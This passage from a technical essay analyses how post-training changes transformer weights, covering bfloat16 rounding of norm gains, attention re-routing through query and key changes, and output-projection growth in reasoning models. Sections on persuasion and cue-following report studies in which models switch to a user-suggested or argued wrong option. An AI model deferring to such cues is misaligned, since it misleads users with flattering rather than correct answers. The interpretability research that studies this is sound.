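The likely reason is that gains are much larger than most other parameters, while the optimizer moves all parameters by similar amounts. When a parameter's gradients keep the same sign, Adam's step is close to the learning rate, whatever the parameter's size.

A bfloat16 number has eight significant bits, so the spacing between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Between 1 and 2 it is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, adds each update to it and rounds the result to bfloat16 for computation. Small updates can accumulate in the master copy, but the bfloat16 value changes only when their sum passes the halfway point to the next value.

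A gain of 1 has to rise by more than 2⁻⁸ before it rounds to the next bfloat16 value, which takes about 3,900 steps of 10⁻⁶ in the same direction. For a weight of 0.01, where bfloat16 values are 2⁻¹⁴ apart, about 31 such steps are enough.

| Starting value | Movement needed to change the bfloat16 value | Steps of 10⁻⁶ needed | Change in the master copy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, moving up | 0.0039 | 3,906 | 0.1% |
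| 1, moving down | 0.00195 | 1,953 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 244 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 31 | 10% |
| 0.004 | 0.000015 | 15 | 25% |

Some runs are too short for a gain near 1 to change at all. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* shows that Adam can't move a parameter by more than about 7.3 times the learning rate in one step at PyTorch's default settings, or 1.16 times at settings common for language models. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for PRIME. They also report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 8,000 steps, more than 20 times as many as PRIME, so PRIME took fewer than 400. Even if every step were as large as possible, a gain would move by less than 0.0015 in total. A gain between 0.5 and 1 has to move by 0.00195 before its stored value changes, so rounding alone would keep it fixed.

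Supervised fine-tuning often uses higher learning rates than reinforcement learning. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a gain of 1 can change after about 200 upward steps or 100 downward steps. Rounding may therefore explain why gains did not change after reinforcement learning, but not He and Cao's result for supervised training.

This explanation is an inference, because none of the studies of rounding reports gains separately, but they support several parts of it. In the five models that "Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity" examined, the median weight magnitude ranged from 0.010 to 0.018, so a gain of 1 is roughly 55 to 100 times as large as the median weight. About 99% of parameters kept the same bfloat16 value at each step even though about 99% received a non-zero gradient, so missing gradients can't explain why so few stored values changed.

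### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues treat rounding as one part of a broader explanation, the Three-Gate Theory. The theory concerns reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Its three gates are a limit on the size of each update, the influence of the pre-trained weights on where the update goes, and rounding.

The limit on size arises because the model learns from its own outputs, and each step changes the probabilities of those outputs only slightly. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If a step changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most K, the parameter change Δ satisfies approximately

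‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ),

where μ is a lower bound on how sensitive the output distribution is to changes in the directions of the update. The inequality covers gains as well as matrices. But measuring this sensitivity in a large reasoning model is too expensive, so the inequality gives no practical figure for how far a gain can move.

The pre-trained weights influence which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In the matrices of one block, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The runs were less likely to change "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix.

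To test whether the pre-trained weights caused this pattern, they rotated attention matrices and reordered heads in two layers of another model without changing what those layers computed. The overlap between runs fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. This is good evidence that the existing weights guide the updates. But principal weights are a property of matrices, so this part of the theory makes no clear prediction for gains.

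Rounding then hides updates too small to change a stored value. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that the stored values of the smallest weights changed more often than chance would predict. This is the closest evidence that rounding explains the unchanged gains, because it shows that a weight's size matters within the matrices. However, their breakdown by parameter type covers seven kinds of matrix and no gains. Reading the gains from the 32-bit master copy after training would test the explanation directly, as would repeating a run with the gains in 32-bit precision throughout.

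### How much movement rounding hides

Weight updates that are individually too small to register in bfloat16 can have a large combined effect. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) took a single optimizer step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and tested the model on 64 logic puzzles. With 32-bit weights, its accuracy rose from 17% to 84%. The bfloat16 copy stayed at 19% over three steps. In full training runs on Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bfloat16 weights changed at each step, and the copy that generated the training text lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer.

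Gains probably contribute little to this hidden movement. When the gain is near 1, an update of size η to W_ij changes the folded weight W_ij γ_j by about η. The same update to γ_j changes thousands of folded weights, but each only by W_ij η, or about 0.01η for a typical weight.

The limits on rotation also imply that rounding gains near 1 hides very little drift. Without rounding, 1,000 steps of 10⁻⁶ in the same direction would change a gain of 1 by 0.1%. If every gain stays within 0.1% of its old value, no concept direction can turn by more than 0.06° in the next sublayer's input.

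The tiny gains on outlier coordinates are an exception. When the gain is 0.004 and the weight is 0.01, an update to the gain changes their product 2.5 times as much as an equal update to the weight. The stored gain can also change after only 15 steps. After 1,000 steps it could rise from 0.004 to 0.005. In the earlier example, with an outlier of 100, that would turn the token's vector by about 0.09° at the next sublayer's input. This rotation is small, but it grows with the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the outlier. These gains are the first to check in a model that has drifted.

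Comparing gains before and after post-training may give different results depending on which copy of the model the laboratory released. Gao and Gao found that a saved 32-bit master copy can score 12 to 50 percentage points below the bfloat16 copy made from it. A comparison of master copies could show small changes in thousands of gains that stay the same in the bfloat16 models people run.

Some training software keeps no 32-bit master copy of the weights, so any update lost to rounding is never recovered. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) found default or documented recipes without a master copy in 9 of 12 open codebases for models that control robots. Checks every 100 steps showed that at least 79% of updates to bfloat16 weights disappeared. In one comparison at a low learning rate, storing the weights in 32-bit precision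 during training raised success on simulated tasks from 5.1% to 80.9%.

Without a master copy, a gain of 1 would never move at the usual fine-tuning learning rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, however long training lasted. A single update would have to exceed 0.00195 to lower it, or 0.0039 to raise it. This too is inferred from the number format rather than observed, because Singh's measurements don't separate gains from other weights.

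### Models that store the gain as 1 + w

Google's Gemma models store a vector w and multiply the normalized stream by 1 + w, so the spacing between representable values depends on the size of w instead of the size of the gain. If w is 0.01, the gain is 1.01, and the stored value can change after 31 steps of 10⁻⁶ instead of thousands. If w is exactly 0, the first update changes it. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss such models, but this result follows from their proof that the spacing in bfloat16 is always between 1/256 and 1/128 of the stored value.

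These models only partly avoid the rounding effect. If pre-training has raised w to 1, so that the gain is 2, the stored steps are as coarse as for an ordinary gain of 1. The software also has to add the 1 in higher precision, because rounding the sum to bfloat16 would bring back the coarse spacing. A gain of 0.004 requires w = −0.996, where neighbouring values are 0.0039 apart. Storing w instead of the gain makes gains near 1 easier to change but the tiny gains on outlier coordinates much harder.

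Even when updates to a gain aren't rounded away, the gain doesn't move far. The 31 steps that change w = 0.01 shift the gain by only 0.00003. A count of changed parameters could therefore include most gains in a Gemma model, even though those changes caused almost no drift. "Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity" reports that about 99% of Gemma-3-4B's parameters stayed the same at each step, but gains make up too small a share of the model to affect that figure.

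The way a model stores its gains also affects the cosine. Suppose a model stores each gain as an offset w from 1, so that the gain is 1 + w. Half the offsets are 0.1 and half are −0.1, and ten gains, split evenly between the two values, rise by 0.2. The cosine between the old and new gains is about 0.99995, but the cosine between the old and new offsets is 0.995. The offsets leave out the 1 that all the gains share, so the same changes lower their cosine about a hundred times as much.

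## How query and key changes re-route information

A change to W_Q or W_K acts only through the attention scores, so its effect depends on what goes into those scores and how the softmax turns them into weights.

Let u_i be the normalized stream of token i before the gain. In a model without biases, the score is

s_ij = u_iᵀ Diag(γ) W_QᵀW_K Diag(γ) u_j / √d_h.

This is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in u_i when u_j is fixed and linear in u_j when u_i is fixed. The gain appears twice because queries and keys share one norm. Most current models also use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The two rotations combine into a single rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K that depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

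### From scores to attention weights

Take one token i, and write s_j for its score with token j and a_j for the attention weight on token j. When the scores change slightly, the weights change by

da_j = a_j (ds_j − Σ_k a_k ds_k).

The sum is the average change in score, weighted by the current attention. A token gains attention only if its score rises by more than this average, so raising every score by the same amount has no effect.

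Let v_j = W_O W_V n_j be the vector that token j contributes, and let v̄ = Σ_j a_j v_j be the head's current write. The write then changes by

Σ_j a_j ds_j (v_j − v̄).

New attention scores therefore change a head's output only if they shift attention between tokens that contribute different vectors. If the tokens contribute nearly the same vector, the head can redistribute its attention substantially and cause little drift.

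Suppose one token has a score of 5 and 999 others have a score of 0. Since e⁵ ≈ 148, the first token gets 148 / (148 + 999), or 13% of the attention. At a score of 6 it gets 403 / (403 + 999), or 29%. The formula for small changes gives only 24%, because it holds the sensitivity a_j(1 − a_j) at its starting value, while the actual sensitivity rises until the token has half the attention.

A larger gain can produce this change. The score grows with the square of a shared gain, so raising every gain in the norm before attention by 9.5% multiplies the score by 1.095² ≈ 1.2, from 5 to 6. The values also grow by 9.5%, which together with the larger attention weight makes the token's contribution to the head's write about 2.4 times as large. Scaling all the singular values of W_Q or W_K by one factor also changes the sharpness of attention, just as changing the softmax temperature does.

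Reinforcement learning is likely to change the gains by far less than 9.5%, because of rounding and small learning rates. A 1% rise in the gains would raise the token's share only from 12.9% to 14.1%, and a 0.1% rise would raise it to 13.0%.

### Biases, norms and saturated heads

The score grows with the square of the gain only if nothing else enters the queries and keys. Some models, such as Qwen2.5, add a bias to each. Write q_i = W_Q n_i and k_j = W_K n_j for the parts without biases. If all gains grow by a factor α, the score (times √d_h) becomes

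(αq_i + b_Q)ᵀ(αk_j + b_K).

The softmax ignores any term that is the same for every token j. Without RoPE, that leaves

α² q_iᵀk_j + α b_Qᵀk_j.

The second term grows only in proportion to α. If the whole score of 5 in the example came from this term, a 9.5% rise in the gains would raise the score to 5.475 and the attention to 19% instead of 29%. With RoPE, the terms that contain b_K depend on the distance between tokens, so they affect the attention weights too.

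Gemma 3 and Qwen3 normalize their queries and keys, which divides out the length of each one. Multiplying every input gain by the same factor therefore leaves the attention weights unchanged, although it still enlarges the values. Doubling W_Q also has no effect. In these models, a change to W_Q can act only by changing the directions of the queries, and the gains of the query and key norms limit how sharp attention can be.

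A head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token hardly responds to small changes. Among 999 tokens with a score of 0, a token needs a score of about 11.5 to hold 99% of the attention. The 9.5% rise in the gains would raise its share to 99.9%, while lowering its score by 1 instead would reduce its share to 97%. When two tokens share the attention equally, lowering one score by 1 changes the split to 73% and 27%. A head focused on one token can still switch to another, but in this example the leading score would have to fall by more than 4.6 before the token lost its majority.

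### Weight changes that cancel

A large change in W_Q and W_K can also have no effect. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which multiplying one head's W_Q and query bias by a constant c and dividing its W_K and key bias by c leaves every attention score the same, with or without RoPE.

When several query heads share a key head, they must all be scaled by the same constant to keep the attention scores unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B has four query heads for each key head. Doubling the query weights of one group and halving its key weights changes 2.6 million weights but no scores, because bfloat16 represents doubling and halving exactly. Further training may still change the two versions differently, because the gradient for W_Q halves and the one for W_K doubles.

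Without RoPE, many more changes to the query and key weights cancel, because replacing W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by Λ⁻ᵀW_K preserves every score for any invertible matrix Λ. In a head with 128 dimensions, Λ has 16,384 free parameters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives how much of this freedom remains with RoPE. RoPE pairs up the head's coordinates and rotates each pair in its own plane, so Λ has to commute with all these rotations. It can then only scale and rotate each of the 64 planes separately, which leaves 128 free parameters. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that this smaller group fully characterizes the symmetries of attention with RoPE.

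Fine-tuning is unlikely to move a model exactly along these directions, but part of an update may lie along them and inflate the measured change in W_Q and W_K. Comparing the product W_QᵀW_K instead, with the gains folded in and RoPE's rotation between the two matrices, removes that part from the measurement.

### When one head's attention decides the answer

The effect of re-routing on a whole model depends on what the affected heads do. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case by giving four models multiple-choice questions, each with a passage that argued for a wrong option. When the passage changed a model's answer, most of the effect passed through one or two heads in the middle layers. In Llama-3 8B, most of it passed through head 24 of layer 17.

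This head copies the option it attends to, so when it attends to option B, it writes a vector that favors answering B. Restoring the head's attention weights from a run without the persuasive passage, without changing its values, raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points. Restoring the head's entire output raised it by 47 points, so the passage acted mainly by changing where the head attended.

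Sun and colleagues then approximated the head's scores by a product of three numbers. Apart from RoPE's rotations, the product is

s_ij ≈ (u_q·x_i) (u_qᵀ W_QᵀW_K u_k) (u_k·x_j) / √d_h,

where u_q and u_k are two fixed directions of length 1. In this simplified form, the first two factors are the same for every option, so they set only how sharp the attention is. The last factor ranks the options. The version that the team fitted keeps RoPE, so its middle factor also depends on the distance between tokens. On the factual questions, it recovered 75% to 80% of the three tokens that each head attended to most.

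To test the ranking factor, they pushed the key of one option along W_K u_k by eight standard deviations. The models then chose that option in 56% to 90% of the factual questions, compared with 25% by chance. The same push in the values, or along a random direction, left the rate at about 25%.

A small change to the keys can have a similar effect. Training a rank-2 addition to W_K for the selected heads raised accuracy on held-out persuasive prompts from 54% to 75% in Llama-3 8B and from 49% to 90% in OLMo-2. Reversing the sign of this addition lowered accuracy to 22% and 7%, respectively. In Llama-3 8B, the addition has 8,448 parameters, about a millionth of the model's total. On the questions without persuasion, the models kept about 95% of their original answers. Training the same kind of addition for random heads in the same layers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

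This is strong evidence that small key changes can redirect a model. But the training targeted the heads that mattered most, and the researchers applied the addition only to the last token's attention in those heads, without merging it into the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over all heads, many of which may hardly affect a given answer.

### Swapping attention between training stages

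In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether new attention patterns explain how a model's behavior changes in ordinary post-training. They used Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages. Both models went through DPO and then a final stage of reinforcement learning.

The test questions are multiple-choice, with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B." The researchers measured how much the cue raised the probability of that option. With mild cues, this effect grew by about 7 percentage points after reinforcement learning in both models. Across five pairs of checkpoints and several kinds of cue, the effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of those increases were statistically significant.

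Tulu-3-70B was the exception. Reinforcement learning had changed only 1.8% of its stored parameters, and the relative change in its weights was 0.0016%. This was 45 times smaller than the change in the 8B model, which was itself only about 0.07%.

Some of the heads involved appear to be the ones that persuasion affects. The strongest heads in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B have the same layer and head numbers as those Sun and colleagues found. In three instruction-tuned models, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads. Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if it attends mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and a writer if it attends mostly elsewhere but resetting it reverses many answers.

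To compare the training stages, they ran the same prompts through the DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints and recorded the attention weights. They then reran each checkpoint with the other's attention weights in six middle layers, just below the first layer that contains a reader, and used the checkpoint's own weights for all other computation. The swap moved the effect of the cue 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, and answers to questions without a cue stayed correct.

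They also swapped the queries, keys and values separately. The table gives the share of the difference that each swap moved, with one figure for each direction of the swap.

| Taken from the other checkpoint | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 72%, 73% | 61%, 62% |
| Queries only | 50%, 46% | 57%, 54% |
| Keys only | 45%, 35% | 22%, 24% |
| Values only | 38%, 33% | 21%, 28% |
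| One fixed query shift per layer | 51%, 50% | 23%, 24% |

Swapping queries and keys together gives the same result as swapping the attention weights, because queries and keys determine those weights. The shares need not add up to 100%, because each swap tests one component on its own. In OLMo, swapping the queries alone has nearly the same effect as swapping the whole attention pattern. In Tulu, swapping the keys has almost as much effect as swapping the queries, and the effect of swapping the values exceeds the 30% limit that the researchers set in advance for "no effect".

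For the last row, they averaged the difference between the two checkpoints' queries at the final token and added that one vector to every prompt's query in a given layer. In Tulu this worked as well as swapping the actual queries. In OLMo it had less than half the effect of the swap and fell below the preset 30% threshold. Random shifts of the same length had almost no effect or moved behavior slightly in the opposite direction.

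### The control that Tulu failed

Replacing attention in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers. The researchers therefore required in advance that the middle layers move the difference more than twice as far as any control set that contained neither those layers nor a reader layer.

Tulu failed because two random sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the middle layers did. Both sets happened to include layer 17, which holds the main writer. In a second round, also with rules fixed beforehand, the random sets excluded layer 17 as well. None of the 20 new sets for each model moved as much as 30% of the difference in either direction. In Tulu, layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68%, and adding the middle layers raised this to 88% and 89%.

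The effect depends on which layers the researchers swap, but in Tulu it isn't specific to the six they first chose. They identified the role of layer 17 using the same questions they later tested it on, and they had only 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo. On two other types of cue, the middle-layer swap moved 48% to 78% of the difference in the three cases where the difference was clear, but one random control in Tulu reached 47%.

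The underlying changes in score may be small. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the attention to the cue by a constant in every layer, before the softmax normalizes the weights to sum to one. Without looking at the answers, they chose the constant so that the readers of one checkpoint attended to the suggested letter as often as those of the other. The constants were 0.85 and 1.3 for Tulu and 0.7 and 1.7 for OLMo. Multiplying attention by λ adds log λ to each score, so these constants shift the scores by only 0.16 to 0.53.

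The shifts moved the cue's effect 51% to 139% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. The intervals are wide because the test had only 24 and 26 usable questions. The 51% result also fell short of the preset 60% target. Still, small shifts across many heads seem to be enough. Scaling attention only at the three readers had no such effect in Tulu, but in OLMo it moved the cue's effect 36% to 37% of the way.

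### Heads that appear in post-training

The pattern swap compares two neighboring stages of training. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) followed attention heads through entire training runs on mathematics. At each checkpoint they estimated how strongly each connection between heads and MLPs affected the output, and kept the strongest ones as a circuit. They call a head emergent if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the original model's.

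In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning added many heads to the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end of training. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, added fewer heads, which entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning makes sparser updates. But in a small Llama-3.2 model, GRPO activated many more heads after step 500, and the pattern looked more like supervised fine-tuning.

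It is unclear how much these heads contribute. Switching off 5 to 10 emergent heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. On the 2025 test, the score fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off emergent heads raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The heads that supervised fine-tuning had added to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B seem more important, since switching off about ten of them often brought scores close to zero.

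A head may join a circuit because its attention changed, because its values or output weights changed, or because it receives different inputs. Park and colleagues also built the two circuits on different texts, using answers in the original model's own style for that model and answers in a reasoning style for the trained model. A new head in the circuit is therefore weak evidence of re-routing, and comparing the circuits doesn't measure drift on the same input.

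### New weights or new inputs

A new attention pattern need not come from new query and key weights. Write δ for the change from one model to its successor. To first order, and leaving out biases, position and query-key norms,

√d_h δs_ij ≈ (δW_Q n_i)·k_j + q_i·(δW_K n_j) + (W_Q δn_i)·k_j + q_i·(W_K δn_j).

The first two terms come from new weights in this head, and the other two come from a new gain in front of it or from drift in earlier layers. Recording the attention pattern shows only their sum. Replacing one model's queries with the other's doesn't separate the terms either, because the swapped queries reflect both the new W_Q and all upstream changes.

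Inputs can re-route attention without any change to the weights, as in the persuasion experiments, where only the text differed. Gupta and colleagues also placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question they gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of questions where an aligned model follows the cue, the base model's rate of choosing the suggested wrong option rose from 22% to 69%.

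To test whether post-training had stored cue-following in the weights, they copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the aligned model, which should have reduced cue-following if it were stored there. The copy made little difference. The supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu-3-8B chose the suggested wrong option on 81% to 82% of prompts, compared with 80% before the copy. In Gemma-2-2b the rate was 95% to 99%, compared with 100% before. Copying one whole attention layer, or the heads' key and value weights in Tulu, had just as little effect.

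However, copying the MLPs of layers 0 and 1 from the fine-tuned Tulu model into its base raised the rate from 21% to 57%, and copying all of layers 0 to 11 raised it to 90%. Part of that increase comes from learning the chat format, since the base model answered only 3% of the questions correctly in that format even without a cue. But the result suggests that much of the change is in earlier layers, and that the later heads respond to it with nearly unchanged weights.

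Adding a single vector to the base model had a similar effect. The researchers computed the vector by averaging the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' residual streams at layer 12 and the last token, on prompts without cues. With this vector added at the same place, the base model chose the suggested wrong option on 87% of 120 held-out questions, compared with 18% without the vector and 78% for the fine-tuned model. A random vector of about the same length made no difference.

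The added vector is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't rotate any concept direction at layer 12. Earlier tokens never receive information from the last token, so the vector can change how later heads attend to the cue only by changing the last token's queries. It can also act through the MLPs, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect passes through attention.

The imitation is imperfect, since without a cue the altered base model answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model. Also, 45 of the 120 test items shared their question with an item used to compute the vector. A vector computed in the same way from general prompts had a cosine of 0.70 with the first one but raised the rate only to 28%. Even a fairly similar vector may therefore fail to reproduce the behavior.

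The fixed query shift in Tulu fits the same explanation. If earlier layers add a constant offset to the stream, an unchanged W_Q turns that offset into a nearly constant shift of the queries. A changed W_Q could also produce such a shift by acting on what the streams of all the final tokens have in common.

Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, removed changes to query weights directly. Deng used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a low-rank addition to selected matrices. Deng trained 50 sets of additions for Qwen3-4B, each on the history of one invented user, and then asked about facts that the history did or did not contain. When the additions to W_Q in layers 21 to 35 were deleted, the model correctly rejected 73% of absent facts, up from 40%, but recalled 22% of present facts, down from 42%. Deleting those in layers 5 to 19 changed neither figure by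 more than 3 points.

Changed query weights can therefore have a large effect in some layers. However, deleting the additions to W_V in layers 21 to 35 had more than half as much effect, so the behavior didn't depend on attention patterns alone. The training also made 20 passes over a short history and about a dozen questions, which probably moved the query weights much further than typical reinforcement learning would.

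Gupta and colleagues swapped activations between the DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of the Tulu and OLMo checkpoints, but copied weights only between base and aligned models. Their results show that attention in the middle layers carries much of the change in behavior, but not how much of that change began in the query and key weights there. The direct test would be to copy only W_Q and W_K for the six middle layers between the DPO and reinforcement-learning versions.

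## How output projection changes alter what is written

The query and key weights set which tokens a head draws on, and the output projection W_O sets which vector enters the stream as a result. Let z be the combined output of a layer's heads at one token, before W_O. In Llama-3.1-8B, z has 4,096 coordinates, 128 for each of 32 heads, and the sublayer writes W_O z. If fine-tuning changes only this matrix, by ΔW_O, then z stays the same for a fixed text and the drift just after the write is exactly

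δ = ΔW_O z.

No softmax or activation function comes in between, so W_O is easier to analyze than the query and key weights. (In models with output norms, such as Gemma 3, the norm rescales the write, and the formula no longer holds.)

### Offset and rotation

Write μ for the average of z over many inputs. Then

ΔW_O z = ΔW_O μ + ΔW_O (z − μ).

The first term is an offset, the same for every input. The second varies with the input and averages to zero. Just after the write, the concept direction becomes

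r' = r + ΔW_O (z̄_1 − z̄_0),

where z̄_1 and z̄_0 are the averages of z over the two classes. The offset cancels, like any drift that both classes share. To turn r, the heads' output has to differ between the classes, and ΔW_O has to map that difference to a vector that isn't parallel to r.

Suppose the heads' output z has a constant part of length 10 and a perpendicular part that is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Let r have length 2, and let the output projection change by the rank-one update ΔW_O = 0.1 b aᵀ, where a is a unit vector in the heads' space and b is a unit vector in the residual stream, perpendicular to r. The update adds 0.1 (a·z) b to what is written, so the drift lies along b on every token, and a affects only its size and sign.

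| Direction of a | Added to harmful prompts | Added to harmless prompts | Rotation of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the constant part | 1.00 b | 1.00 b | 0° |
| Along the concept part | 0.10 b | −0.10 b | 5.7° |
| Halfway between | 0.78 b | 0.64 b | 4.0° |

The first update causes ten times as much drift as the second but doesn't rotate any direction. In the third, the offset makes up 99% of the drift's mean squared length, yet r still rotates by 4°.

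Such an update can change each weight very little. If a and b are spread evenly over their coordinates, each of the 16.8 million entries of W_O changes by about 0.00002, which is 0.2% of a weight of 0.01. In bfloat16, rounding would erase the change except in weights smaller than about 0.0078 in magnitude.

In some heads, z has a large constant part. A head that attends almost entirely to the start-of-text marker outputs nearly the same vector at each token. Qwen2.5 models also add a bias to the values, and averaging leaves this bias unchanged because attention weights sum to one. Any change to W_O in these models therefore adds the change times the bias at every token. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, describe the reverse case, where changing the value bias by a vector adds W_O times that vector at every position.

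Reinforcement learning seems to change W_O along particular head coordinates. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs and found that the changed entries formed stripes along columns of W_O, in similar places in most runs. The update adds column j of ΔW_O to the output for each unit of z_j, so whether a stripe produces an offset or a rotation depends on how z_j behaves. However, the comparison shows only which stored values changed. Rounding lets small weights change first, so a stripe may partly reflect a column of small weights.

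### How far W_O moves in reasoning models

In some released models, fine-tuning has changed W_O far more than any other attention matrix. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, compared base models with the reasoning models that DeepSeek made from them by supervised training on long worked solutions. For each type of matrix, they computed the norm of the difference between the two models. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the difference for W_O was at least twice that for any other type. It was also the largest at 7, 8 and 70 billion, and the second largest at 1.5 billion.

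A weight's relative change is its change divided by its original value. The relative changes in W_O formed two peaks in models of every size, while those in every other linear module formed a single peak around zero.

He and Cao studied several of the same models using the singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, which describes a matrix as a list of input directions, each paired with an output direction and a strength called a singular value. They divided each singular value in the fine-tuned model by the corresponding one in the base model. Except for the smallest singular values, the ratio was nearly the same throughout a matrix and across layers.

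| Base model | W_O, instruction-tuned | W_O, reasoning | Other matrices, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90 | 1.36 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.91 | 1.38 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

In the two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models, every type of matrix shrank by 9% to 10%. Weight decay would produce this pattern, but it can't explain why W_O grew.

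The growth explains the size of the change that Shao and Wu measured. If every singular value of a matrix grows by 40%, the matrix has changed by at least 40% of its original norm, whatever happened to its directions. The growth doesn't explain the two peaks, because multiplying every weight by 1.4 would give one peak at +0.4.

Neither work explains why training would enlarge W_O so much. Adam moves all weights by similar amounts, so it is surprising that one type of matrix changed by 40% and the others by at most 5%. All four reasoning models come from DeepSeek's distillation, so the growth may be due to that recipe rather than to reasoning training in general.

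Enlarging W_O can turn a concept direction even if none of the matrix's own directions rotate. Suppose the two classes differ by a vector of length 2 before attention, and attention adds a perpendicular difference of length 0.5. Multiplying W_O by 1.4 increases the added difference to 0.7, which turns the concept direction by 5.3°. If attention instead adds its difference along the existing direction, the same scaling lengthens the combined difference without turning it.

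He and Cao suggest that the larger W_O makes the model more confident in a few tokens, so that it ends its answer less often and reasons for longer. They didn't return W_O to its old size to measure the effect on accuracy or answer length. In one experiment they gave all matrices their base singular values, but reported only how widely attention spread over the tokens. The spread hardly changed in Qwen-based models and increased in Llama-based reasoning models.

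### Swapping W_O and training it alone

Shao and Wu tested whether W_O carries the ability to reason by copying it from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into its base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and leaving everything else unchanged. They tested the modified model on the 2024 AIME.

| Copied from the reasoning model | AIME 2024 score | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.067 | 2,421 |
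| W_O | 0.200 | 5,418 |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V | 0.000 | 2,058 |
| MLP matrices | 0.000 | 15,532 |
| Everything (reasoning model) | 0.233 | 11,892 |

With the new W_O, the base model solved six of 30 problems instead of two, while the reasoning model solved seven. The gain of four problems could be luck. The longer answers are less likely to be luck, but both effects might come from the new matrix's larger magnitude. Multiplying the base model's own W_O by 1.36 would test that. He and Cao propose starting reasoning training from a W_O scaled up in this way, but they don't report trying it.

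In larger models, from 7 billion parameters up, copying W_O still lengthened the answers and did no harm, but it no longer brought a notable gain on hard mathematics. Shao and Wu suspected a mismatch between the normalization parameters of the two models, but when they copied those parameters together with W_O, the model still failed to reason well. They then suggested that the rest of the base model was incompatible with the new normalization parameters. He and Cao found that the gain vectors kept almost exactly the same direction, so any mismatch would have to be in their lengths or in a few coordinates.

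A failed swap of W_O from the reasoning model into the base model doesn't rule out an important role for W_O, because the matrix was trained on the reasoning model's head outputs but receives the base model's after the swap. Gupta and colleagues' test, which copied the query and output weights of six heads with little effect, has the same limitation.

Shao and Wu avoided this problem by training W_O in place. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions, freezing different parts of the model across runs. In every run, they also trained the token embeddings, the output head and the normalization parameters, because training failed to converge when they froze the embeddings and output head.

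| Trained in addition to embeddings, output head and norms | Trained parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 0 | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
| Nothing further | 1.5 billion | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| W_O | 3.2 billion | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O | 5.6 billion | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 |
| All other weights | 32.8 billion | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |

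In the second row, training without W_O lowered the scores on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so the embeddings and norms can't explain the improvement by themselves. The normalization gains also had little room to change, since about 310 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would typically change a gain of 1 by no more than about 0.3%.

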